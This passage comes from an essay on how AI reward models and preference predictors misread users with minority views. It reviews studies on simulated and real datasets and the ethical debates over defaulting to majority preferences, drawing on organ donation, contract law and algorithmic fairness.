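A model that scores below 50% picks the response the user rejected more often than the one she preferred. On DSP, choosing the opposite of what the ordinary model recommended would match the preferences of minority users 68.5% of the time. GPO was 80.6% accurate overall on Personal-LLM but wrong about two thirds of the minority's choices, which can't be inferred from the overall figure.

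One of the three personalisation methods, P-RLHF, reduced the gap between the groups from 31 points to 19 on Personal-LLM and from 47 to 9 on DSP, with almost no effect on the majority. The other two either left the gap about the same or widened it.

The users in both datasets are simulated. For Personal-LLM, the researchers created 100 users, each a weighted mixture of the same ten existing reward models. They chose a setting that puts nearly all of a user's weight on one model, so the 100 users are close to copies of those ten. For each request, a user prefers the response it scores highest out of eight and rejects the one it scores lowest. The minority is the 15% of users whose choices the others agree with least. These 15 users have 20 test pairs each, so GPO's 34% comes from 102 correct predictions out of 300.

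For DSP, the researchers created 500 users and assigned each a favourite style. The favourite was academic for 60% of users, business for 25%, literary for 5%, entertaining for 5% and plain for 5%. Each pair contains a response in the user's favourite style and one in another style picked at random.

This design makes very low accuracy for the minority almost inevitable. A shared score has to rank the five styles in one order for everybody, and the order with the fewest errors puts academic first and business second. The score will therefore wrongly predict the choice of a user who likes the literary style whenever the alternative is academic or business, which is half the time. On average, it gets half of the three small groups' remaining comparisons right, so the minority's accuracy would be 25%. The majority's would be about 93%. The ordinary model's figures of 31.5% and 78.8% are closer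 together, probably because it did not always recognise the styles. Making a shared model better at recognising styles would therefore widen the gap.

These results show that the training method can produce large inequalities, but not how large they are among real users, because the researchers chose the size of each group and how strongly the groups disagree. The simulated users are also more rigid than people. In one example, a user who likes the literary style "prefers" rhyming advice on how to look for a job, though a real lover of poetry may well want plain advice on that subject. And simulated users have no views that a prediction could misrepresent, so these errors are only analogous to attributing false views to real people.

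*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison, reached a similar conclusion about the minority. It tested eight methods on three datasets, including a version of Personal-LLM in which eight reward models simulate eight users. The majority vote agreed with one of them, User 8, on only 33% of pairs. The ordinary model failed to capture User 8's preferences, while a separate model trained only on User 8's choices preserved them. The shared personalised model, which used the same method as P-RLHF and had the best average accuracy, preserved them only partly. This minority is a single simulated user, so the result is more an illustration than an estimate.

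### Smaller gaps among real people

The only human dataset in that comparison contains the choices of five people who judged summaries of Reddit posts. A majority vote agreed with each of them on 81–87% of pairs, which left little to personalise. Nearly all the methods did about equally well.

PRISM, a harder test, is a dataset of how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses, often on controversial subjects. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used choices by 720 of these people to test a reward model that explains its scores in words. The model reads three of a user's earlier choices, writes a description of the user and a weighted list of what they seem to value, and scores new responses against that list.

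To check whether the model favoured common types of user, the researchers sorted similar descriptions into groups of 18 to 930 test cases. Accuracy was 65.32% when every case counted equally and 65.21% when every group counted equally. The first figure would be clearly higher if the model were more accurate for large groups than for small ones, so this is evidence against the pattern that Zhao and colleagues found. Accuracy in individual groups ranged from 58% to 75%, but half the groups had 105 cases or fewer, and chance alone would produce about that much variation.

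An ordinary Bradley-Terry model did show a gap on the same data, with accuracy falling from 63.4% to 60.6% when the groups counted equally. The drop was much larger in the simulated data, where giving the minority and the majority equal weight lowered the model's accuracy by about 11 points on Personal-LLM and 17 on DSP.

*P-GenRM* may hide some of the people who matter most here, because it groups users by model-written descriptions, while *PAFO* groups them by how rare their choices are. Someone whose description resembles hundreds of others may still reject what most of those people choose, and the group's average hides the errors in predicting her choices. Equal accuracy is also easier to achieve when accuracy is low for everyone. P-GenRM was only about two points more accurate than an ordinary model of the same size, and VPL and GPO were less accurate than that model, at 58% and 57%.

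Real users whose preferences run consistently against the majority's also seem to be rare in PRISM. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained an ordinary reward model on PRISM and then compared its scores with the ratings from 0 to 100 that 1,394 people had given. For each person, Raj fitted a line

rating = slope × model's score + baseline

and pulled the estimates toward the average by the shrinkage formula described earlier. A negative slope would mean that the person tends to dislike what the model scores highly, as DSP's minority does. Only one of the 1,394 people had one. Shrinkage may have concealed others, since some people had given as few as six ratings. But if the pattern holds, most people whom a shared model misreads disagree with it about particular responses and agree with it about many others.

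Correcting for each person's slope and baseline made the model's probabilities more accurate, lowering the average Bradley-Terry loss by 5.7%. The median improvement was close to zero, because the benefit went to a minority of people who used the rating scale in unusual ways. Demographic information would not have identified them. Raj compared the fitted lines with age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English, and the only reliable link was with gender, which explained 1.8% of the variation in people's baselines. The correction also did not change which response the model ranked higher, because a positive slope keeps the scores in the same order, so accuracy stayed at 68.3%. When a person prefers the lower-scored response, the corrected model better estimates how likely she is to disagree with the ranking, but it still predicts the wrong choice.

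Some apparent errors in predicting real people's preferences come from the people's own inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM in which someone rated the same response to the same request twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers searched for such cases, so the number does not show how common they are. Simulated users never contradict themselves in this way, which makes their preferences easier to learn.

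### Preferences that the choices cannot reveal

The small gaps in PRISM may also reflect the responses people had to choose from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If every reply on offer is secular, a religious user's choice shows only which secular reply she dislikes least. A reward model can learn to predict that choice and score well on similar test pairs without learning that she wanted a reply that affirms her faith.

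The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked one of four responses, three of which the researchers had prepared to represent different values. In every country, people's choices ranged widely between religious or traditional values and secular ones, and between security and self-expression. The responses of 21 language models varied less, and in English they were almost all secular and favoured self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers drew four responses from one model, as developers often do when collecting choices, 60–80% of the sets contained no traditional response or none that emphasised security.

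Standard training methods could not learn these preferences from PRISM's responses, although PRISM is the most diverse of the earlier open datasets. Equal accuracy on PRISM is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, because a model may predict religious and secular users equally well on choices that don't involve their differences. The survey used another language model to classify the values in responses, and that model was right in 80–91% of test cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

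### Giving the minority more weight

Developers can change how a model learns from uncommon preferences, whether or not there are also limits on what a system may do with its predictions. The simplest change is *reweighting*, which makes each minority choice count more in the average loss.

Reweighting helps little if the model can't tell users apart. In the 80/20 example, A keeps the higher score until each choice of B counts four times as much as a choice of A. Beyond that point B has the higher score, and the model is wrong about the 80% instead of the 20%. A personalised model can avoid this by using the extra weight to learn how the two groups differ.

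Zhao and colleagues applied several repairs to P-RLHF, the strongest of the three personalised methods in their comparison.

| Accuracy | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF, no repair | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Penalty for unequal results | 71.3% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
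| Further training on minority only | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Reweighting helped both groups on Personal-LLM. On DSP it corrected about 46 errors for the minority and added about 172 for the majority. Whether that is acceptable depends on how one compares a small group's losses with a large group's. The researchers tried only mild weights, from 1.1 to 1.3, while a group of 15% would need a weight of about 5.7 to have the same total influence as the other 85%. Of the weights that reduced inequality, they reported the one that was best for the majority. A heavier weight might help the minority more but add more errors for the majority.

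A more demanding approach is to minimise the loss of whichever group is worst off. In the 80/20 example, ordinary training leaves each person who prefers A with a loss of 0.22 and each person who prefers B with a loss of 1.61. Giving A and B equal scores makes the larger loss as small as possible, and everyone's loss is then 0.69. But a chatbot that chooses between equal scores at random gives 50 people in every 100 the response they like less, up from 20. As with reweighting, a model that can distinguish the groups can avoid this trade-off.

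Worst-group training can also fail when the group with the highest loss is the one whose members answer least consistently, because extra training can't make their choices predictable. The extra training could even worsen predictions for a group whose unusual preferences are stable and learnable. Zhao and colleagues mention two worst-group methods, MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization, but include neither in their comparison.

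### Separate models, and one model that learns from them

Training a separate model for each person removes the majority's influence, which is why it worked for User 8. But it requires an unrealistic amount of data. The dataset contains 333,000 samples for eight users, or at least 40,000 each. Dong and colleagues also found, on the two simulated datasets, that fitting a reward model to one user's choices lowered its scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. A model that has learned someone's unusual tastes may therefore be worse at spotting dangerous or mistaken answers, which that person would probably not endorse.

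Using one model per group requires less data from each person, but the operator has to know which group a user belongs to. The table shows how much less accurate predictions would be for a user assigned to the wrong group. On DSP, the model further trained on the minority's choices correctly predicted 82.7% of those choices but only 49.4% of the majority's, which is no better than chance.

The preferences of people who seem similar to a user can also be poor predictors of the user's own. When P-GenRM scored responses using only the preferences of the eight most similar users, its accuracy on PRISM fell from 65.3% to 57.7%. Accuracy rose to 68.1% when it combined eight other users' preferences with 16 separate assessments of the user's own, slightly higher than with 32 assessments of the user's own preferences.

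PAFO tries to combine the advantages of separate models and a shared one through *distillation*, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of others. It has three steps:

1. Train a personalised model on everyone's choices. Because common preferences dominate, this model serves as the specialist for the majority.
2. Give copies of it further training on the choices of each minority group, to produce specialists for those groups.
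3. Start the final model from a minority specialist and train it on everybody. For each pair of responses, it learns both from the user's actual choice and from the lead that her group's specialist gives to the chosen response.

The specialist's lead shows how strongly members of the group tend to prefer one response, which a single recorded choice does not. The operator needs to know people's groups only during training. After that, the model uses a user's identifier and a few of their earlier choices. The simulated users in the test also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show how well PAFO would work for new users.

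Its stated aim is a *Pareto improvement*, meaning that at least one group gains and none loses. Compared with P-RLHF, both the minority and the majority gained on both datasets. Compared with the ordinary model on DSP, the minority's accuracy rose from 31.47% to 74.47%, while the majority's slipped from 78.76% to 78.72%, or four more errors in 8,500 predictions. This is not strictly a Pareto improvement, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Zhao and colleagues describe the majority's accuracy as "essentially preserved."

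A more serious doubt is that the majority on DSP combines two groups, the 60% of users who like the academic style and the 25% who like the business style. The published averages do not separate them, so a gain for the larger academic group could hide a loss for the business group. The same is true of the three minority styles. The researchers would have to report all five groups separately to show that no group lost, and even then some individuals within a group might be worse off.

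PAFO also achieved only 29% of the specialist's improvement for the minority on Personal-LLM and 37% on DSP. On Personal-LLM, the error rate was still 25% for minority users, compared with 9% for the majority.

### Collecting different choices

No change to the loss can teach a model a preference that the recorded choices never expressed. Zhang, Milli and colleagues therefore asked a single model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values, so that each response made another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that emphasised security from 30% to 53%. Training on these sets taught models all four kinds of value better than training on responses drawn independently from 21 different models.

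The number of people making the choices also matters. Barreto and colleagues prove a limit on how far a reward model's performance on its training data can differ from its performance on the whole population. Collecting more choices from the same people lowers that limit only up to a point, because those people may not resemble everyone else, whereas recruiting more people keeps lowering it. For a fixed number of choices, the limit is lowest when each comes from a different person. But a developer who wants to personalise the model faces a trade-off, because learning what is distinctive about a person takes several of her choices.

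The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues built with their new method, contains 233,319 comparisons from people in the five countries they had surveyed. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. Researchers could use those sets to compare a reward model's accuracy for people who chose the most popular response with its accuracy for people who chose another, without simulating either group.

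## Whether defaulting to the majority wrongs the people it misreads

Unequal error rates are not automatically unjust, and defaulting to the majority has a serious defence. When a predictor knows little about individuals, predicting the majority's answer for everyone misreads the fewest people. It also treats everyone by the same rule, so nobody can complain that others got special treatment.

### The case for making the fewest mistakes

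Philosophers have argued about this defence in connection with organ donation. In an opt-in system, surgeons may take organs only from people who registered as donors, while in an opt-out system, which relies on *presumed consent*, they may take organs from anyone who did not register an objection. One objection to the opt-out system is that surgeons will sometimes take organs from people who didn't want to give them. Gill (2004), in *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation*, agrees that this is unfortunate, but argues that it is morally no worse than failing to take organs from someone who wanted to donate. If a false endorsement and a missed endorsement are equally bad, the better policy is the one that produces fewer of them in total. Zambrano (2021), in *Fewer Mistakes and Presumed Consent*, calls this the Fewer Mistakes Argument. Most Americans wish to donate, so presumed consent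 would plausibly frustrate fewer wishes.

A majority in favour of organ donation doesn't by itself show that an opt-out system would make fewer mistakes than an opt-in one, because a default affects only people who never registered a choice. Suppose 70 people in 100 want to donate and 30 don't. In an opt-in system, 50 of the 70 register, so surgeons miss 20 willing donors. If 20 of the 30 objectors would register under an opt-out system, surgeons would take organs from the other 10 against their wishes, and the opt-out system would make fewer mistakes. If only 5 objectors would register, surgeons would take organs from 25 people against their wishes, and the opt-in system would make fewer.

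People who object to donating their organs may well fail to opt out, because they have no reason to do so if they don't know they are donors by default. MacKay, in *Opt-out and consent*, cites a European survey in which only 28% of people knew their country's rules on organ donation. The figure was 19% in Austria and 21% in Spain, which both have opt-out systems.

Gill also limits his argument to people who can no longer be asked. As MacKay explains, Gill distinguishes two models of respect for autonomy. One forbids interfering with a person's body without explicit permission, and the other requires treating the body as the person would wish. Gill thinks the first model should govern the treatment of competent people but can't govern that of brain-dead patients, because doctors have to do something with their bodies and the patients can't authorise any of it. So doctors should follow the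 patients' wishes as well as they can, which means making the fewest mistakes.

The traveller on the train is competent but can't be reached. Under Gill's own distinction, the fact that most users would agree doesn't entitle her assistant to send out her passport number. The assistant can also do nothing, though she would then lose a seat. Gill's argument fits an unconscious patient much better, because withholding a treatment is as much a decision about the patient as giving it.

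MacKay objects that even there the argument considers donors only once they are brain-dead, when they were competent for years beforehand. A registration policy is a way to find out what competent people want. He argues that respect for autonomy requires asking people in advance if asking isn't an unreasonable burden, there is a real chance the decision will have to be made, and the choice is likely to matter to them. In one of his cases, a surgeon doesn't know his patient's religion, but he knows that she may need a blood transfusion while unconscious and that a fair number of people in the area are Jehovah's Witnesses. It would be strange for him to assume she would accept blood because most patients do, when he could ask her before the operation.

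The philosopher Ben Saunders argues that a person who doesn't opt out has actually consented, provided the government has clearly explained what silence means and objecting is easy. MacKay replies that the person must also understand that her silence counts as consent, and the survey suggests that most people don't. By the same reasoning, a user hasn't consented to her assistant's permissions if she never opened the settings page that listed them.

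MacKay's objection works best for requests that a designer can foresee. An assistant could ask during setup whether it may give identity documents to travel companies, but it could not ask about everything, because a questionnaire covering every possible request would fail his condition about cost. He also allows that other considerations, such as the need for organs, may justify an opt-out system even if it fails to respect autonomy. He claims only that making fewer mistakes does not amount to respecting people's autonomy when they could have been asked.

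### Majority rules in contract law

Courts face a similar problem when a contract doesn't cover the point in dispute. They fill the gap with a *default rule*, which applies unless the parties agree otherwise. *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (Porat and Strahilevitz, 2014) describes the most influential theory, which is that the rule should be whatever most parties would have chosen. American commercial law, for example, makes the seller's place of business the default place of delivery. If that suits most buyers and sellers, they don't have to negotiate it, and the rest can agree on another place in their contract.

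This defence depends on the minority being able to reject the default before it affects them. A buyer who wants home delivery can ask for it, but a user whose assistant has silently predicted her approval doesn't know there is anything to reject, and some of the assistant's actions can't be undone.

A default can also depend on who the person is. Porat and Strahilevitz suggest home delivery as the default for a buyer in a wheelchair who orders a large television. They also cite research on wills, in which 55% of married fathers but only 34% of married mothers left everything to their spouse. Since only the fathers' figure is a majority, a rule for people who die without a will could reasonably differ between fathers and mothers. Sunstein (2013), in *Deciding by Default*, thinks it is increasingly possible to personalise defaults, and in principle to design one for each person. He also thinks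 requiring people to choose for themselves may be best when they prefer to choose, can usefully learn about the options, and differ in relevant ways.

One objection to personalised defaults is that they judge people by statistics about their group. Porat and Strahilevitz answer that a uniform default also judges people by statistics, in this case about everybody. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers a uniform default because they think it avoids generalising, but it leaves open whether either kind of default is acceptable.

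How much personalisation helps depends on the information available. Porat and Strahilevitz describe a pilot survey of about 340 people in which social conservatism explained 9% of the variation in propensity to be an organ donor. They think that is probably too little to justify different defaults for conservatives and liberals. By the shrinkage formula, an estimate based on social conservatism would move only 9% of the way from the average to a person's actual position.

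Sometimes the better default is the one that only a minority wants. Porat and Strahilevitz imagine a medical equipment shop where many customers, though fewer than half, have disabilities, some of them invisible. If the shop delivers to people's homes by default, customers without disabilities can ask to collect their purchases, perhaps for a discount, and nobody has to mention a disability in front of other customers. This rule puts the burden of speaking up on the people who can bear it most easily. Critics point out that such rules usually make more people opt out, which is itself a drawback.

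Porat and Strahilevitz also make an exception when one kind of error is worse than the other. Society may think it better for some tenants to pay for an unwanted guarantee of habitable housing than for others to go without one they turn out to need badly. This conflicts with Gill's premise that both kinds of mistake count the same. Even if that premise is right for organs, it is wrong for many requests to an assistant. If disclosing a passport number to a fraudster is ten times as bad as losing a seat, 20 false endorsements do more harm than 80 missed ones, and the majority default is the worse policy even though it makes fewer errors.

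### Equal reliability and unequal error rates

Another objection to defaulting to the majority is that the errors fall unfairly on some groups, regardless of how many errors there are or how much harm they do in total. Testing this requires a measure of fairness, and computer scientists have proposed several that conflict with each other.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed *equalised odds*. Applied to endorsement, this requires the predictor to correctly predict "yes" equally often in every group among people who would agree, and to wrongly predict "yes" equally often in every group among people who would refuse.

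A reasonable predictor can easily fail this test. Suppose 80% of people in group A would endorse some action, while 40% of people in group B would. In both groups, 90% of the predictor's "yes" answers are right, and it answers "yes" for 90% of the people who would endorse the action.

| Per 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would endorse | 80 | 40 |
| Would refuse | 20 | 60 |
| Endorsers correctly predicted | 72 | 36 |
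| Refusers wrongly predicted to endorse | 8 | 4 |
| Share of refusers misread | 40% | 6.7% |

An operator who checked the "yes" predictions would find them equally reliable in both groups. But someone who would refuse is six times as likely to be misread in A as in B.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) gave the general relationship. If p is the share of a group who would endorse, v the share of "yes" predictions that are right, and s the share of endorsers the predictor finds, then

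share of refusers misread = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × s

The predictor misreads 4 × 1/9 × 0.9, or 40%, of refusers in A and 2/3 × 1/9 × 0.9, or 6.7%, in B. Since v and s are the same in both groups, the whole gap comes from p. If the groups have different shares of people who would endorse, an imperfect predictor with equal v and s must misread different shares of their refusers.

Closing the gap in error rates means giving up something else. If the predictor misread 40% of refusers in B, as it does in A, it would make 24 false endorsements there instead of 4, and only 60% of its "yes" predictions for B would be right. Lowering A's rate to 6.7% is more attractive, but it requires either better information about people in A or wrongly predicting "no" for more of those who would agree.

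Reporting probabilities instead of yes or no doesn't avoid the conflict, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Let x be the average probability of "yes" that the predictor gives to people who would refuse, and y the average it gives to people who would endorse. If the predictor is calibrated within a group, its average probability for the whole group equals p, so

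(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

In A, x must be 4 times (1 − y), and in B it must be two thirds of (1 − y). The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the predictor is certain and right about everyone. So unless the same share of each group would endorse, a fallible predictor that is calibrated in both groups can't treat refusers the same in A as in B and also do so for endorsers.

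### Do the gaps show unfairness?

These results show that a predictor can't satisfy every criterion, but they don't establish which criteria matter. Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that most of them aren't required for fairness. His argument uses coins whose exact chances of landing heads are known, and this version of it uses simpler, invented numbers. Each of 200 people holds a coin labelled with its true chance of heads, either 75% or 25%. One room has 80 of the 75% coins and 20 of the 25% coins, and the other has 20 of the 75% coins and 80 of the 25% coins. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads for every 75% coin.

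In the first room, about 35 coins land tails, and the predictor wrongly predicts heads for 20 of them, or 57%. In the second, about 65 land tails, and it wrongly predicts heads for 5, or 8%. Yet it uses everything there is to know about each coin and ignores which room the coin is in, so it is hard to see whom it treats unfairly. Hedden concludes that, of the criteria he considers, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness.

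Robert Long reaches a similar verdict in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021), arguing that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant. The earlier example shows why someone might think so. Suppose 60 more people who would refuse join group A, and the predictor is right about all of them. The share of A's refusers that it misreads falls from 40% (8 of 20) to 10% (8 of 80), but it still misreads the same 8 people, and none of the original members are better off.

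Deborah Hellman defends a related measure, the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that a prediction's reliability bears on what we should believe about someone, but fairness usually concerns what we do, which depends on how we weigh one kind of mistake against the other. A difference in the ratio between groups is a reason to suspect unfairness, though not proof of it, because someone may have weighed the two kinds of mistake differently for different people.

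In the example, the result of her test depends on whether one compares error counts or error rates. The predictor makes 8 false endorsements and misses 8 endorsers in A, and makes 4 of each error in B, so the ratio of counts is one to one in both groups. The ratio of rates is 40% to 10% in A and 6.7% to 10% in B. A majority default applied separately to each group looks suspicious on either measure. It would make 20 false endorsements and miss nobody in A, and would miss 40 endorsers in B without making any false endorsements. Dissenters in A would have their data sent out against their will, and endorsers in B would lose services they wanted.

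Hedden and Long seem right that a gap alone does not establish unfairness. But the predictor in the coin case has all the information that could be available in advance, while real predictors have less and some don't use all of it. In the surveys described earlier, a simple regression detected differences in attitude between groups that most language models missed given the same inputs. A person misread because a developer didn't use her answers has a complaint that the holder of an unlucky coin doesn't. A gap between groups is therefore a useful warning, but investigators still have to find out whether better use of the information would have made it smaller.

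Part of a measured gap may also come from the recorded answers. If people in A answer more hastily than people in B, more of the apparent errors about A may be predictions that the person would accept on reflection.

### Holders of rare views are a different kind of group

The fairness criteria were designed for groups such as men and women, or Black and white defendants. They fit poorly when people are grouped by whether their view is common or rare, because a person's group is then determined by the answer being predicted. Equalised odds is undefined for such groups, because a group of refusers contains no endorsers.

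One can still compare the share of refusers who are misread with the share of endorsers who are. These shares can differ for purely arithmetic reasons, without any prejudice. Suppose a predictor says "yes" for as many people as would really say yes. Each endorser it misses must then be balanced by a refuser it wrongly counts as an endorser, so the two kinds of error are equal in number and the smaller camp has the higher error rate. In group A, 8 errors of each kind are 40% of the 20 refusers but only 10% of the 80 endorsers. In group B, where refusers are the majority, 4 errors of each kind are 6.7% of the 60 refusers and 10% of the 40 endorsers.

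Being a small demographic group has no such effect. If 3% of a population belonged to some religion and its members gave the same mix of answers as everyone else, a predictor that ignored religion would misread them at the average rate. When such a group does have a higher error rate, the cause must be something else, such as a different distribution of views, poorer data or a stereotype in the model. It is worth finding the cause because some of these can be removed.

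It follows that people with rare views can reasonably complain about how much more often they are misread than other people, but not merely that they are misread more often. In the earlier 80/20 example, the designer could have read three quarters of the refusers correctly by following the personal cue, though this would have caused five more errors per 100 people.

### Being judged as an individual

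Some critics of patient preference predictors would object even if the errors were shared equally. They think inferring a patient's choice from her age, sex or region treats her merely as a member of a group and ignores her ability to form and revise preferences for her own reasons.

Defenders reply that predicting a choice is different from claiming that something determined it. If people born in one region more often refuse aggressive treatment, a predictor can use that fact without implying that the region caused the refusals or that anyone born there had to refuse. Prediction therefore doesn't deny free choice, just as a wife who predicts that her husband will order fish doesn't deny his freedom.

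A more troubling comparison comes from the law of evidence. Suppose a blue bus kills a man, and one company owns 99% of the blue buses in town. Many legal scholars think a court shouldn't hold the company liable on that figure alone, even though civil claims usually need only be more likely true than not. The figure isn't evidence of how the company's driver behaved. A predictor that relies only on demographics seems to have the same defect.

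Defenders of these predictors reply that doctors can combine the prediction with what the family knows, so it need not be the only evidence. When a patient has no family and left no instructions, they argue, there is no individual evidence to neglect. They add that statistics in court have to overcome a presumption that the defendant isn't liable, whereas doctors would mostly consult a predictor when no treatment is clearly the right default.

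That last answer is persuasive for an incapacitated patient whose doctors are equally ready to treat or not. It doesn't apply to an assistant with someone's passport number. There is a presumption against giving away another person's documents, and by the defenders' own reasoning, statistics about other users may be too weak to overcome it.

Critics also object to the kind of facts a predictor uses. An elderly Catholic might regard her faith, but not her age, as a reason to choose a treatment. If the predictor uses both, it may predict her choice in a way she would reject. Defenders reply that the predictor uses her age as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason for wanting it, and that whether the treatment fits her values doesn't depend on how it was predicted. They imagine a patient who is ashamed of her birthplace and doesn't want it considered, even though including it would raise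 the chance of giving her the treatment she wants from 55% to 75%. They argue that leaving it out would respect that wish but put a more important one at considerable risk.

Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, finds the defence convincing against the older objections but adds one of his own. His objection concerns higher-order preferences, which are preferences about other preferences. A patient might want a treatment but not want a computer to work out that she wants it. Mainz doesn't claim that the objection is decisive, but he thinks it is at least as powerful as the older ones.

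Such preferences may be common. In the pilot survey on organ donation, only 36% of donors and intended donors supported presumed consent, compared with 8% of non-donors. So most of the people whom presumed consent would have read correctly still didn't support it. The participants were recruited online and don't represent the American public, but the result is a problem for anyone who defends majority defaults by appealing to what people want. The majority may want to donate and also want to be asked. Opinion seems more favorable to patient predictors, since most of the people Howard and colleagues interviewed would support one that improved accuracy.

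Proposals for more personalised predictors have not satisfied every critic. *Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a race to build increasingly personalised versions, in the hope that more detailed data will bring predictions closer to patients' true preferences. The model that Earp and colleagues propose would learn from the patient's own writing, so its predictions would not rest only on other people's choices. But Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, deny that digital twins respect patient autonomy. Daus (2025), in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, criticises the argument that a personalised predictor would respect autonomy better because it is more accurate than a relative.

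Giving a system a person's own answers also doesn't guarantee that it will rely on them. In the experiment with swapped profiles, language models had those answers but largely followed the demographic profile. A company could truthfully advertise such a system as personalised even if it made nearly the same predictions for everyone of the same income and religion.

The complaint is strongest when a person has given an instruction. In the 80/20 example, the majority's answer outweighed a single "no" cue. That is sensible if the cue is a passing remark in an old email, but absurd if it is "never share my passport number" or a signed refusal of blood. Such statements are decisions, and an operator who sets one aside because of statistics about other people, however strong, has overruled the person who made it. Without an instruction, the individualist argument seems to require that a predictor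 use the personal evidence it has, but it doesn't show that using general evidence is wrong when there is nothing else to go on.

### Being spoken for falsely

Falsely attributing a view to someone can harm them even if nobody acts on it. Researchers who study algorithmic bias distinguish *representational harm*, which a system does by portraying people falsely or demeaningly, from the harm of depriving them of some good. Suppose a manager asks an employee's AI assistant whether she supports moving the office, and it wrongly answers that she does. Even if the move never happens, she has to correct a statement she never made, and the manager may suspect that she has changed her mind.

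Misreading one person can also harm others who share her view. Pew's digital twins made Republicans who did not approve of President Trump look much rarer than they are. A Republican in that group who relied on the results might conclude that she was nearly alone. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson make a related point about models that present outsiders' impressions as the views of disabled or non-binary people.

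Porat and Strahilevitz also worry that if the law gave a mother's estate mostly to her children and a father's mostly to his spouse, it could strengthen the stereotype that mothers care more about their children. Another default they discuss would change a woman's surname when she marries unless she objects. This would match what most women do, since only about 10% of married American women in one study had kept their own surnames. Sunstein rejects the idea as discriminatory, and Porat and Strahilevitz agree that a rule based on gender alone is undesirable, partly because the custom has a sexist history. They are more open to a rule that combines many characteristics. Their hypothetical example is data showing that 88% of male vegan philosophers with a certain car take their wives' names.

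The surname case also shows how a default can create evidence that appears to support it. Some women reportedly kept their names because they couldn't be bothered with the paperwork. If the default were reversed, some would presumably end up with their husbands' names for the same reason. A model trained on the resulting records would count them as women who preferred the change, and its next predictions would be more confident.

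The best defence of defaulting to the majority is that predicting someone's view doesn't require claiming to speak for them. "About 80% of people like her would agree" can be true even if she would refuse, and it doesn't attribute a view to her. Friends and relatives often guess at each other's opinions, usually without causing offence, because listeners know they are guessing. This is a fair defence of a probability that is labelled as one, but not of an assistant that reports "she agrees", or signs her name to something, based on the same 80%.

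Accuracy does not completely remove the problem. If the employee did support the move, the assistant's answer would be right about her opinion but still suggest that she had been asked and had committed herself. People with common views therefore also have some reason to object, though they lose less because they would usually accept the words attributed to them.

### Many errors on one person

Each of the arguments above can apply to a single prediction, but an assistant makes thousands, and an error that would be trivial once may be serious if it keeps happening to the same person. An average error rate doesn't show how errors are distributed among people. Suppose a predictor answers 20 questions about each of 1,000 people and is wrong 10% of the time, making 2,000 errors. It could be wrong twice about each person, or wrong on all 20 questions about 100 people and right about everyone else.

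| How the 2,000 errors fall | People never misread | People misread six or more times |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | about 122 | about 11 |
| All on the same 100 people | 900 | 100 |

In the second case, the assistant misreads 100 people on every question. They would find it useless, or worse, while 900 others would not see the problem.

Sharing a model has a similar effect across companies. Suppose five services each misread a tenth of their users. If their errors were independent, only one person in 100,000 would be misread by all five. If they all use the same model in the same way, one person in ten would be. Each company could report 90% accuracy in either case, but in the second, a misread user gains nothing by switching to a competitor.

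In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman discuss arbitrary decisions about jobs and loans. They argue that such a decision by one employer isn't necessarily a moral wrong, but becomes one when a widely used algorithm shuts the same people out of many opportunities. A misread preference is often less serious than a lost job, but the combined harm could still be large for someone who depends on an assistant for correspondence, shopping and medical appointments.

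There is a good defense of the majority default if people take turns being in the minority. Suppose 20 questions each split people 80 to 20, and each person's answers are independent of one another. Only about 1% of people would agree with the majority every time (0.8²⁰). Everyone else would be misread at least once but would gain on most of the other questions, so almost nobody would have reason to want a different rule. Political theorists similarly argue that losing now and then is part of a fair voting procedure, but that people in a permanent minority have a grievance.

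People's views on different issues aren't independent. Someone whose religion shapes her opinions on medicine, privacy and family life may be in the minority on all of them, so a predictor that defaults to the majority would misread her each time. It is uncertain how much existing predictors' errors fall on the same people. Peng and colleagues' twins fit political moderates better on average, which suggests that some people are persistently predicted less well. The machine-bias studies suggest otherwise, as does Raj, who found no more than one person whose ratings ran consistently against a reward model's scores.

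The errors also depend on the model. Pew's GPT twins were wrong about everyone who was not dissatisfied with the country, while its Opus twins came close to the true total. A second service using a different model might therefore predict many of those people's views correctly.

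## Setting and dividing a limit on errors

Even if an operator accepts that its assistant will misread some people more often than others, the operator still has to decide how sure the assistant should be before acting, how many mistakes to allow, and how to divide them among users.

### When to act and when to ask

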